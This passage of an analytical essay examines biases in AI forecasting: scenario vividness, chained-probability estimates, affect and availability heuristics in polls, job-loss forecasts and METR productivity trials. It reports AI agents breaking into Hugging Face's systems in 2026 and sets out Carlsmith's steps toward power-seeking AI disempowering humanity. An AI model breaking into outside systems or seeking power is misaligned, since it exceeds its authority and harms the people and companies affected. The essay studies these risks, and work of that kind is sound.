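Most of what the graders could measure depends on a few trends. Someone who had written in April 2025 only that AI would keep improving at its recent, faster rate might have scored about as well, without inventing a plot or a company called OpenBrain. To find out whether the detail added anything, graders would have to score the claims that do not follow from the trends and compare them with what a well-informed person would have guessed.

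Getting the early steps right is also weaker evidence for the ending than it seems. In the chain of five steps, each 80% likely, the chance of the whole rises from 33% to 51% once the first two have happened, because fewer steps are left. The remaining steps are no more likely than before unless they share causes with the first two. AI 2027's boldest claims are about what happens after AI takes over AI research, and good predictions about revenue in 2026 are weak evidence for those claims.

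Kokotajlo's record gave readers another reason to trust the scenario. In 2021 he had published a similar story about the years to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the new scenario, jokes that Kokotajlo got it all right and then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025. His record is a reason to take him seriously, though people are more likely to remember a 2021 scenario that did well than one that did badly. But it would be just as good a reason if his next forecast had been three sentences long. A reader who believed AI 2027 because of the record and the trends had grounds for it, but one who believed it because she could picture it would have believed an equally vivid story about AI stagnating,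 and Kokotajlo's record doesn't make her reasoning any better.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A sceptic might respond to all this by dividing every AI forecast into steps and multiplying. Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples comes from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, which comes to roughly 2%, and Trump won the nomination. One surprising result doesn't prove a mistake, but Yudkowsky objects to the method, which can go wrong in three ways:

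- Forecasters forget to assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the beginning, so his chance at the fifth should be higher.
- They dislike giving a stage 97% or 99%, even when it deserves it. Ten stages at 90% give 35%, but ten at 99% give 90%.
- They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it.

With enough stages, a person who commits these errors can make almost anything look improbable while every single guess seems moderate.

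The best-known stepwise estimate about AI comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that by 2070, AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened.

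| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands strategy | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem worth using | 40% |
| Some systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
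| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%, but small changes in the same direction alter the result greatly. Raising each probability by ten percentage points (and the last to 100%) gives 13%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people can say with confidence whether the third step deserves 40% or 50%, so a forecaster's habitual caution or alarm could make an eightfold difference. Carlsmith published several reviewers' views alongside his own, and their overall estimates ranged from far below 0.1% to well above 50%. In 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

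Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of those who gave a much higher figure, objected to the structure of the argument as well as the numbers. He thinks that disaster can happen in many ways, while survival requires a long chain of successes. One could just as well list five things that must go right, such as companies noticing the danger in time and governments agreeing on what to do. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 33% and the chance of disaster is 67%.

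But the second list is no more neutral than the first. Someone who accepted both would believe in a 5% chance of disaster and a 33% chance of safety, leaving the other 62% unaccounted for. At least one list must contain unnecessary steps or probabilities that are too low. A simple way to find such mistakes is to work out the chances of failure and success separately and check that they add up to 100%.

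Carlsmith formally avoided the first of Yudkowsky's three errors by making every step conditional on the ones before. It is harder to tell whether he fully imagined a world in which the first four steps had happened when he judged the fifth. Still, having six steps does not make his estimate a fallacy. Multiplication is correct when the steps are necessary and the probabilities are right, and the gambling experiments suggest that people who judge a chain as a whole will overrate it. Carlsmith's list also lets Soares identify the step he rejects, which would be impossible if each had given only a total.

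### What scenarios do well

A detailed story makes its writer's assumptions visible. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to state how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, so others could discover that the figure was too high. If they had written only that AI would "increasingly contribute to its own development", nobody could have corrected them. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. This was sensible because a second story with a different ending reminds readers of possibilities the first one left out.

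Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that military planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely each one is. Zvi applies this to AI, arguing that a plan is bad if it works only when nothing drastic happens in 2027, and also bad if it fails when the drastic events come later.

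The story about the AI auditor is useful in the same way, even if no tax-software company ever releases one. Anyone who writes it has to decide who will pay when the AI signs false accounts, and why an insurer would take on that risk. A forecaster could answer "2032" without thinking about insurers.

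## Vivid cases and feelings as guides to risk and benefit

An underwriter deciding whether to cover an AI auditor's mistakes has no past claims to consult. Suppose that last month another firm's AI auditor approved false accounts and newspapers widely covered the scandal. She may now think such failures are common because she can easily remember one, which is an example of the availability heuristic. She may also have come to dislike AI auditors and, through the affect heuristic, doubt that they save clients much time, although the scandal is not evidence of how much time they save.

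The two shortcuts often work together because people recall emotional events more easily, as Davies and Roy-Stang point out. The shortcuts can also make AI seem safer than it is. If last month's big story had been about an AI system that caught a fraud every human auditor had missed, the insurer might have set her premium too low.

### Why useful things seem safe

In surveys since the 1970s, the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they have tended to think it is. They rate smoking and food additives as risky and not very useful, and vaccines and X-rays as useful and safe. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people attach good or bad feelings to their mental images of things, and draw on those feelings to judge both risk and benefit.

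They found the pattern suspicious because they thought risk and benefit probably go together in the world. People put up with a dangerous activity only if it is useful. Suppose there are 100 inventions, of which 25 are useful and safe, 25 useful and dangerous, 25 useless and safe, and 25 useless and dangerous. Governments ban the last group. Of the 75 that remain, 25 (33%) are dangerous, but of the 50 useful ones, 25 (50%) are dangerous. Someone who learns that one of the remaining inventions is useful should therefore think it *more* likely to be dangerous, but people who rely on their feelings will think it less likely.

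Finucane and colleagues argued for this positive relation between risk and benefit but did not measure it. The relation also depends on society having had time to abandon inventions that are both dangerous and useless. Society has not yet done this for the possible uses of AI, so a list of them may well include many that are both.

The link between people's ratings of risk and benefit could also arise without feelings. Someone rating the risk of cars might subtract their benefits first and report what is left. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test this explanation against their own, which is that feelings produce the link.

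In the first experiment, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and chemical plants. About half of them had roughly five seconds for each rating, with an on-screen countdown, and the others could take as long as they liked. Time pressure leaves less time to reason, so it should make people rely more on their feelings. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' ratings of risk and benefit. It averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it, though such small groups give imprecise results. When the researchers calculated a correlation across the items for each student, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of only borderline statistical significance.

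In the second experiment, more than 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale and raised their average benefit rating from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text did not discuss benefits. Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. The texts changed the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

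In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much each text changed the rating it was *not* about.

| Subject of the text | Other rating | Average change on a ten-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
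| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |

The first three changes are in the predicted direction, but the last is not. Participants who read that a technology had few benefits believed this but did not judge the technology more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that low benefits may not arouse much feeling, or that people know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous.

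They also stress that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. Many people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Some participants may also have reasoned sensibly from the text on the benefits of nuclear power, which mentioned that it already produced a substantial share of American electricity. A reader could infer that the authorities would not allow this if it were very unsafe. The experiments are good evidence that information about benefits changes judgements of risk, but weaker evidence that feelings are the reason.

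### How Germans rate 71 possible effects of AI

The same link appears in opinions about AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany. The survey contained 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI improves our health" and "AI divides society". Each participant rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The averages below are on a scale from −100 to +100.

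| | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |
| Correlation between a person's average risk and benefit ratings | −0.30 | −0.64 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit was much weaker among them. The affect heuristic would predict this weaker link if experts have more knowledge to draw on and so depend less on a general feeling. But the survey is correlational, and the groups differed in more than expertise. The experts had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 78% of the experts were men. They also build AI for a living, which gives them a reason to like it.

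Part of the correlation may come from the statements themselves. "AI destroys humanity" describes something dangerous and useless, so a person could rate it high on risk and low on benefit without relying on feelings. Because each participant got 15 statements at random, someone who happened to get several disasters would have a high average for risk and a low one for benefit. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of −0.52 between risk and benefit when the public's answers are analysed statement by statement. This does not independently confirm the result, since the answers came from the same 1,100 people.

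The likelihood ratings matter more for forecasting. If people's hopes or fears affected their forecasts, their ratings of how likely a development was should be related to their ratings of how good or bad it was. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between the public's ratings of likelihood and value was only 0.05. Members of the public who viewed AI more favourably overall also didn't expect noticeably more of the developments to happen (a correlation of 0.04). Among the experts, the correlation between favourability and expectations was 0.39. The survey can't show whether liking AI raises experts' expectations or the reverse, but it gives no reason to think that feelings affect only the public's forecasts.

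The public rated particular disasters as much more likely than the experts did. It gave "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" a likelihood score of +18, while the experts gave it −24. For "AI destroys humanity", the scores were −20 and −76.

### Headlines and killer robots

News and films may contribute to the public's pessimism. Brauner and colleagues suggest that popular portrayals of AI tend to emphasise the dystopian side, but the earlier research they review is more mixed. One study found that three decades of coverage in *The New York Times* had been more positive than negative, while another found that newspaper headlines became more negative after the launch of ChatGPT. These studies don't show how the coverage affected readers. Even a correlation between people's reading and their fears would be hard to interpret, because worried people may look for worrying news.

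Repetition could matter as well as vividness. Davies and Roy-Stang describe the illusory truth effect, a tendency to believe claims one has heard many times, even when they contradict what one already knows. Repeated headlines about extinction may convince readers that AI threatens humanity, whatever evidence the articles contain, and companies may convince people that their products are thoroughly tested by saying so often enough. Davies and Roy-Stang did not test either of these effects on beliefs about AI.

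In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, that tested the effect of news by assigning headlines at random. People who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. So headlines can change what people say they worry about, at least for the length of a survey. Whether this makes their forecasts better or worse depends on whether the headlines were accurate and typical of the evidence.

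Fiction is a simpler case because it is not evidence. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky criticised people who cite *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in arguments about AI as if the films were records of real events. A screenwriter chooses a robot war because it makes a good film, not because it is likely. Yudkowsky added that a film can distort the judgement even of people who don't believe it. Someone who says the future won't be like *The Terminator* is still using the film as a starting point, and may never consider dangers that would make a dull film, such as companies gradually and irreversibly handing decisions over to AI.

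Dismissing a danger because it sounds like science fiction is as much a mistake as expecting it for that reason. If screenwriters choose plots without regard to likelihood, a film about killer robots should not raise or lower a forecaster's estimate of that danger.

### Polls after the break-ins of 2026

Real incidents are harder to judge because they can be both vivid and informative. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in and similar incidents received wide coverage. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a mid-September *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults in which 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*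 (2026), published two weeks later, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

The pollsters asked different questions, so the difference between 63% and 73% does not mean that concern rose in those two weeks. Concern also differs from a forecast. A person who gives human extinction a 5% chance, the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, has good reason to be concerned about it while thinking it probably won't happen.

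YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question in 2023 and 2026. The share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If vivid news were enough to raise concern, it should have affected conservatives too. So should new evidence, unless conservatives saw less of it or trusted it less. Political loyalty may partly explain the difference, since President Trump has played down the danger. The comparison also covers three years of AI progress, so it can't isolate the effect of one summer.

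Americans' opinion of AI was also getting worse before the incidents. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. If that trend had continued, the figure would have risen by another six points by September. The *Politico* poll also followed calls by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk to slow the development of advanced AI. About half the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

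### New evidence or a vivid memory?

Even if the break-ins did increase concern, the increase could be reasonable. Suppose that in June a person thought there was a 10% chance that advanced AI agents would prove very hard to control. She also thought that agents would have a 60% chance of breaking into an outside company by September if they were hard to control, and a 20% chance if they were not. By Bayes' rule, after the break-in her probability should be

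(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25%

An increase from 10% to 25% is therefore a sound response to the evidence. If she then reads ten more articles that repeat the same facts and goes up to 50%, the second increase comes from how strongly the incident stands out in her mind (its salience). A poll in September would show only the two increases combined.

The September polls are some evidence that people were not just reacting to the latest vivid case. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people using it to harm others. Quinnipiac University Poll found the same order. The break-ins were examples of AI acting on its own, so people who judged only by the latest news should have worried about that most. However, cases of misuse, such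 as scams with fake voices, are also easy to remember.

If people rely on the affect heuristic, a bad feeling about AI should also make them expect fewer benefits from it. Yet according to CBS News, most Americans still thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted to stop its development completely. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a similar mix of opinions in its title. These national figures don't rule out the affect heuristic, because some people may see only benefits and others only risks. CBS News also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. This fits the affect heuristic, but job losses are also a good reason to expect other problems.

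An experiment could separate the effect of salience from the effect of evidence. A pollster would find people who already knew the main facts about the break-in, remind a random half of them about it, and then ask everyone how likely an AI catastrophe was. The reminder would contain no new information, so if the reminded group gave higher answers, salience would be the cause. To measure the effect of evidence, the pollster would need to ask the same people for forecasts before and after the next incident, and preferably again months later, when it was no longer in the news.

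### Dangers without an example

Availability can also make people underestimate a danger. Davies and Roy-Stang, citing Yudkowsky, note that nobody can remember an event that wiped out humanity, so people may find extinction hard to take seriously. The lack of an example is weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of twenty years without one would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so twenty such years would do little to distinguish a 1% yearly risk from no risk. Years when AI systems could not have caused a catastrophe are no evidence about what more capable systems will do.

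A small disaster can also mislead people about what a large one would be like. In a 2008 chapter on global risks, Yudkowsky cited research finding that people on flood plains tended to treat the worst flood they had experienced as the worst possible, and that those who had seen only small floods prepared only for small ones. Someone who takes the Hugging Face break-in as the model for AI accidents might likewise prepare mainly for data theft.

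None of this justifies giving extinction a high probability. Most disasters that have never happened never will, and being unable to recall an example doesn't show how likely this one is. People have to judge the risk from other evidence, such as whether AI systems have the abilities needed to cause extinction and whether their developers can stop them.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

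Feelings also respond poorly to the size of a harm. Scope neglect means giving almost the same response to harms of very different sizes. In the best-known experiment, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their household would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil-polluted ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

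Kahneman proposed that people picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and answer according to how the picture makes them feel. Critics replied that the questionnaire had also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population. Someone who cared about the species' survival could reasonably see little difference between these. Other studies that asked people how much they would pay for environmental protection have found that people will pay more to protect more.

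Scope neglect might lead a person to feel about as worried by an AI accident that would kill a thousand people as by one that would kill a billion, and so to want the government to spend about as much on preventing either. Her priorities would be mistaken even if her forecasts of both accidents were accurate.

The German survey does not show scope neglect for AI risks, although some of its results look like it. The public gave "AI supervises our private life" a risk rating of +67 but "AI destroys humanity" only +42, and the experts gave them +65 and +31. Both groups thought surveillance was likely and the destruction of humanity was not, and they may have included likelihood in their ratings of risk. A proper test would give several groups the same probability of an AI accident, vary only whether it would kill a thousand people, a million or everyone, and ask each group how much the government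 should spend to prevent it.

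## From what AI can do to what happens to jobs and growth

Forecasts about jobs have far more history to draw on than forecasts about AI causing human extinction, because machines have often taken over human work. Still, a person asked what will happen to accountants may instead consider whether AI can do accounting tasks and report the answer as a forecast for the occupation. AI can't replace accountants unless it can do their tasks, but a system that reads invoices perfectly could leave a country with fewer accountants, the same number, or more.

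### From tasks to jobs

Before a new ability changes employment, firms have to adopt the system, someone has to check its work, and clients have to decide how much more accounting to buy if the price falls. Take an invented industry in which accountants spend 60% of their hours on tasks that AI can do. Firms hand over half of that work, and after checking, AI saves 80% of the time on it. The total saving is

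0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 24%

so the same accounts take 76% as many hours as before. Say that wages made up 70% of the old price, that the AI system costs 3% of it, and that firms pass all their savings on to clients. The new price, as a share of the old one, is

0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 + 0.03 = 86.2%

The effect on jobs now depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which clients buy more when the price falls by 1%. If wages and working hours per person stay the same, then, as a share of its old level,

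employment = 0.76 × 0.862^(−e)

| Elasticity of demand | Change in amount of accounting sold | Change in number of accountants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | −24% |
| 0.5 | +8% | −18% |
| 1 | +16% | −12% |
| 2 | +35% | +2% |
| 3 | +56% | +19% |

The AI system is equally good in every row, but employment falls if the elasticity is below about 1.85 and rises if it is above that. Someone who predicts that 60% of accountants will lose their jobs because AI can do 60% of the work is wrong in all five cases. Demand can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. With an elasticity of 0.5, a new tax law that created 25% more work would turn the 18% loss into a 2% gain.

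Higher demand can't protect an occupation indefinitely, though. If AI saved 99% of the hours, the price would still be about a third of the old one, because rent, software and other costs would remain. The price elasticity of demand would have to be above 4 to keep every accountant employed.

Accountants went through a milder version of this. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the economist Christoph Herpfer recalls that people in the 1990s expected spreadsheets to make accountants obsolete. Instead, spreadsheets took over routine calculations, and accountants moved into more complex advisory work.

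### Radiologists after ten years

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists, but not enough. Herpfer puts the increase over the decade at about 10%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) cites a larger increase of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Radiologists' average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won’t replace human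 workers*.

Hinton was more accurate about the task than about the job. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 system that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they are used at another hospital, according to Slashdot's summary of Mousa's article. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's remark in 2016, writes that AI has done well where the data are clean and the task is to detect something specific, but that such cases are a minority. Someone still has to know what to look for and choose the right model.

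Mousa's figures also show how little of the job was at stake. Radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images, and 48% of them use AI at all. Even if AI did all the image reading for everyone who uses it, it would free only

0.36 × 0.48 = 17%

of the profession's hours. If the amount of work then rose by 25%, as radiologists' case loads did between 2018 and early 2025, hospitals would need 3% more radiologists than before.

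AI may have created some of that extra work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that AI tools have made scans faster and cheaper to produce, and Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) adds that some tools will increase the volume and pace of radiologists' work. Checking AI's readings also takes time, and the radiologist Curtis Langlotz notes in Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* that even a system that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that a person would not. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

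However, the US population has also aged and more people have health insurance, so the number of radiologists might have risen without AI, perhaps by more than it did. The figures refute the forecast that the profession would disappear, but they don't show that AI created jobs for radiologists.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists is a clear case of treating a forecast about a task as a forecast about an occupation. He has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. He may have used a shortcut or just chosen his words badly, but anyone who took the advice in 2016 gave up a career in which demand was about to exceed supply. Some of his critics have also confused the task with the occupation. AI Forecast Ledger marks his forecast as missed because the number of radiologists grew, but the forecast it quotes was that deep learning would "do better than radiologists",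 and the number of radiologists doesn't measure that.

Radiology is only one occupation, and it became famous because a forecast about it failed, yet it is now a favourite example of why AI will not replace people. Someone who looked at telephone switchboard operators instead might conclude the opposite, because their job was mostly one task and nearly vanished once machines could do it.

### The 47% estimate

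In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict these judgements from the skills each occupation requires, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and used it to rate 702 occupations. The model gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation, and physicians and surgeons, a category that includes radiologists, 0.4%.

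Later researchers got much lower figures by looking at the tasks that individual workers reported. In 2017 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn found that this step alone reduced the share of US jobs at high risk from 38% to 9%. A 2018 study for the OECD put the US figure at about 10%.

Judging whole occupations can give a different result from judging individual workers. Suppose that 40 out of 100 bookkeepers spend 90% of their time on automatable tasks, while the other 60, who also deal with clients, spend 65%. The average is 75%. If a job counts as high-risk above 70%, judging the occupation by its average puts all 100 at high risk, while judging each worker puts only 40 there. Judging each worker could also raise the total, because an occupation averaging 60% may contain some people above the line. It lowered the total in the real data because many people in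 "automatable" occupations also do work that seemed hard to automate, such as advising customers or training colleagues.

The experts who labelled whole occupations in the original research may have taken a shortcut by picturing a typical accountant at a typical task. But Frey and Osborne asked only what computers would be technically able to do, "perhaps" within "a decade or two", and said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear. Readers who took 47% of jobs being at high risk to mean 47% unemployment made a separate mistake of their own.

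So far, the number of accountants and auditors has grown, from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is evidence against the popular reading of the estimate, but not against the claim that machines could do the work. It also doesn't show that 9% was right, because the task-based researchers were also judging what could be automated, and they did so before language models could draft a letter to a client. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) still calls Frey and Osborne's work the standard baseline for classifying exposure to computerisation.

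### Other people's jobs

People expect AI to change other people's work more than their own. In a survey published in 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 62% of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over the next twenty years, while 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Two Pew reports from 2025 suggest a similar gap. In one, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over twenty years. In the other, 32% of workers expected it to lead to fewer opportunities for themselves.

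This gap can arise without wishful thinking. Suppose all workers correctly believe that AI will transform 30% of jobs, but nobody knows which. Everyone can then reasonably expect a major impact on workers in general but probably not on themselves, since each has only a 30% chance of being affected. The gap would be as wide as possible even though nobody was too optimistic. The 2023 sample also included retired people, who have no job to lose.

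A better test would be to ask workers for percentages. If workers think AI will eliminate 20% of jobs, their estimates of their own chances of losing their jobs should average 20%. What individual workers know about their own jobs can't change that average. If 80 out of 100 workers know they are safe and say 0%, the other 20 should say 100%. If the average is only 8%, the group is too optimistic about itself or too pessimistic about everyone else. Pew's yes-or-no questions don't allow this calculation.

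A 1980 study by the psychologist Neil Weinstein provides separate evidence that people are optimistic about themselves. He asked students to compare their chances of various events with their classmates', and on average they thought themselves less likely to be fired from a job. The average student's risk can't be lower than the group's average, so what the students privately knew about themselves does not explain the result.

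The error could also be in what people believe about other people's jobs. An accountant knows how much of her week goes on calming clients and chasing missing papers, but she may picture a radiologist as someone who looks at scans. She would then be judging the radiologist's whole job by its most visible task. Even the AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey tended to put work like their own among the last to be automated. They may know something about it that outsiders don't, but if people in every occupation expected theirs to be last, they couldn't all be right.

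Comparing accountants' and outsiders' forecasts for accounting with what later happens to it would help separate optimism from knowledge. Effects on total employment have been small so far, which supports people's calmer view of their own jobs, but most of the twenty years Pew asked about are still to come.

### Faster by feel, slower by the clock

In a randomised trial by METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, experienced software developers misjudged whether AI saved them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without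 AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
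| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. But even a 2% slowdown means AI did not save time, though the developers thought it had cut their working time by a fifth.

The developers had a fair idea which tasks would be long, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated about 0.6 with the time the tasks took. They misjudged the difference that AI made, which is harder to notice because nobody did the same task both ways. Experience could hardly have corrected their expectations, because each developer completed only about 15 tasks. If the times varied by about two hours around a two-hour average, the difference between one developer's average times with and without AI would have a standard error of about an hour, while a 19% slowdown amounts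 to 23 minutes.

Something else must then have shaped their estimates. They may have judged effort instead of time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, checking AI's output, waiting or doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and an hour of checking may feel shorter than an hour of concentrated programming. They may also have remembered AI's immediate successes better than the work they had to throw away, though they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Or they may have anchored on their own forecast, since their estimate of 20% is close to the 24% they had predicted. Becker and colleagues list trading speed for ease among the factors whose effect on the slowdown is unclear, and the trial wasn't designed to show what they had judged instead of time.

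The outside experts never felt the work become easier, but they could draw on earlier studies. In one, AI cut the time developers took to write a basic web server by 56%. In another, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers finished a complex task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. A forecast of 38% or 39% lies halfway between those results. The experts may have used a sensible base rate from the wrong kind of work, because AI helps people less when they already know their code thoroughly.

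By 2026 the results had changed, but they were harder to interpret. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated its trial with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had taken part before took an estimated 18% less time (with a range from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR regards these figures as very weak evidence. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers. Many others refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The tasks on which AI saves the most time were therefore probably missing, and METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to allow for the missing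 tasks and developers, and estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

People report far larger gains when they describe their own work. In a May 2026 survey, also by METR (2026), the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, which would mean taking 67% less time. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when the trial measured a slowdown. They were not the people in the trial, and value is not the same as speed, but recalling a gain a year later is weak evidence that it happened.

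### Use at work and revenue

Even a large saving per task has little effect on the economy if few people use AI. LEAP's experts predicted that AI would assist 4% of US working hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. Todd reports that the actual figure for the end of 2025 was 5.7%.

The forecast for 2025 is almost the same as the last measurement, about 4.1% in November 2024. The experts expected the share to hardly grow between that measurement and 2025, then to grow by about 35% a year until 2030. That looks like anchoring on the latest published number, although a cautious person might also doubt that such a new measurement was accurate. The starting point also affects the forecast for 2030, because growth of 35% a year from 5.7% would bring the share to about 26% by the end of that year instead of 18%.

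Forecasts of company revenue were further off. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or a similar calculation.) The survey gave forecasters a current figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on August 2024 data for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion.

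The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure the survey supplied. Applying the same multiple to the correct figure gives

3.4 × $6.4 billion = $21.8 billion

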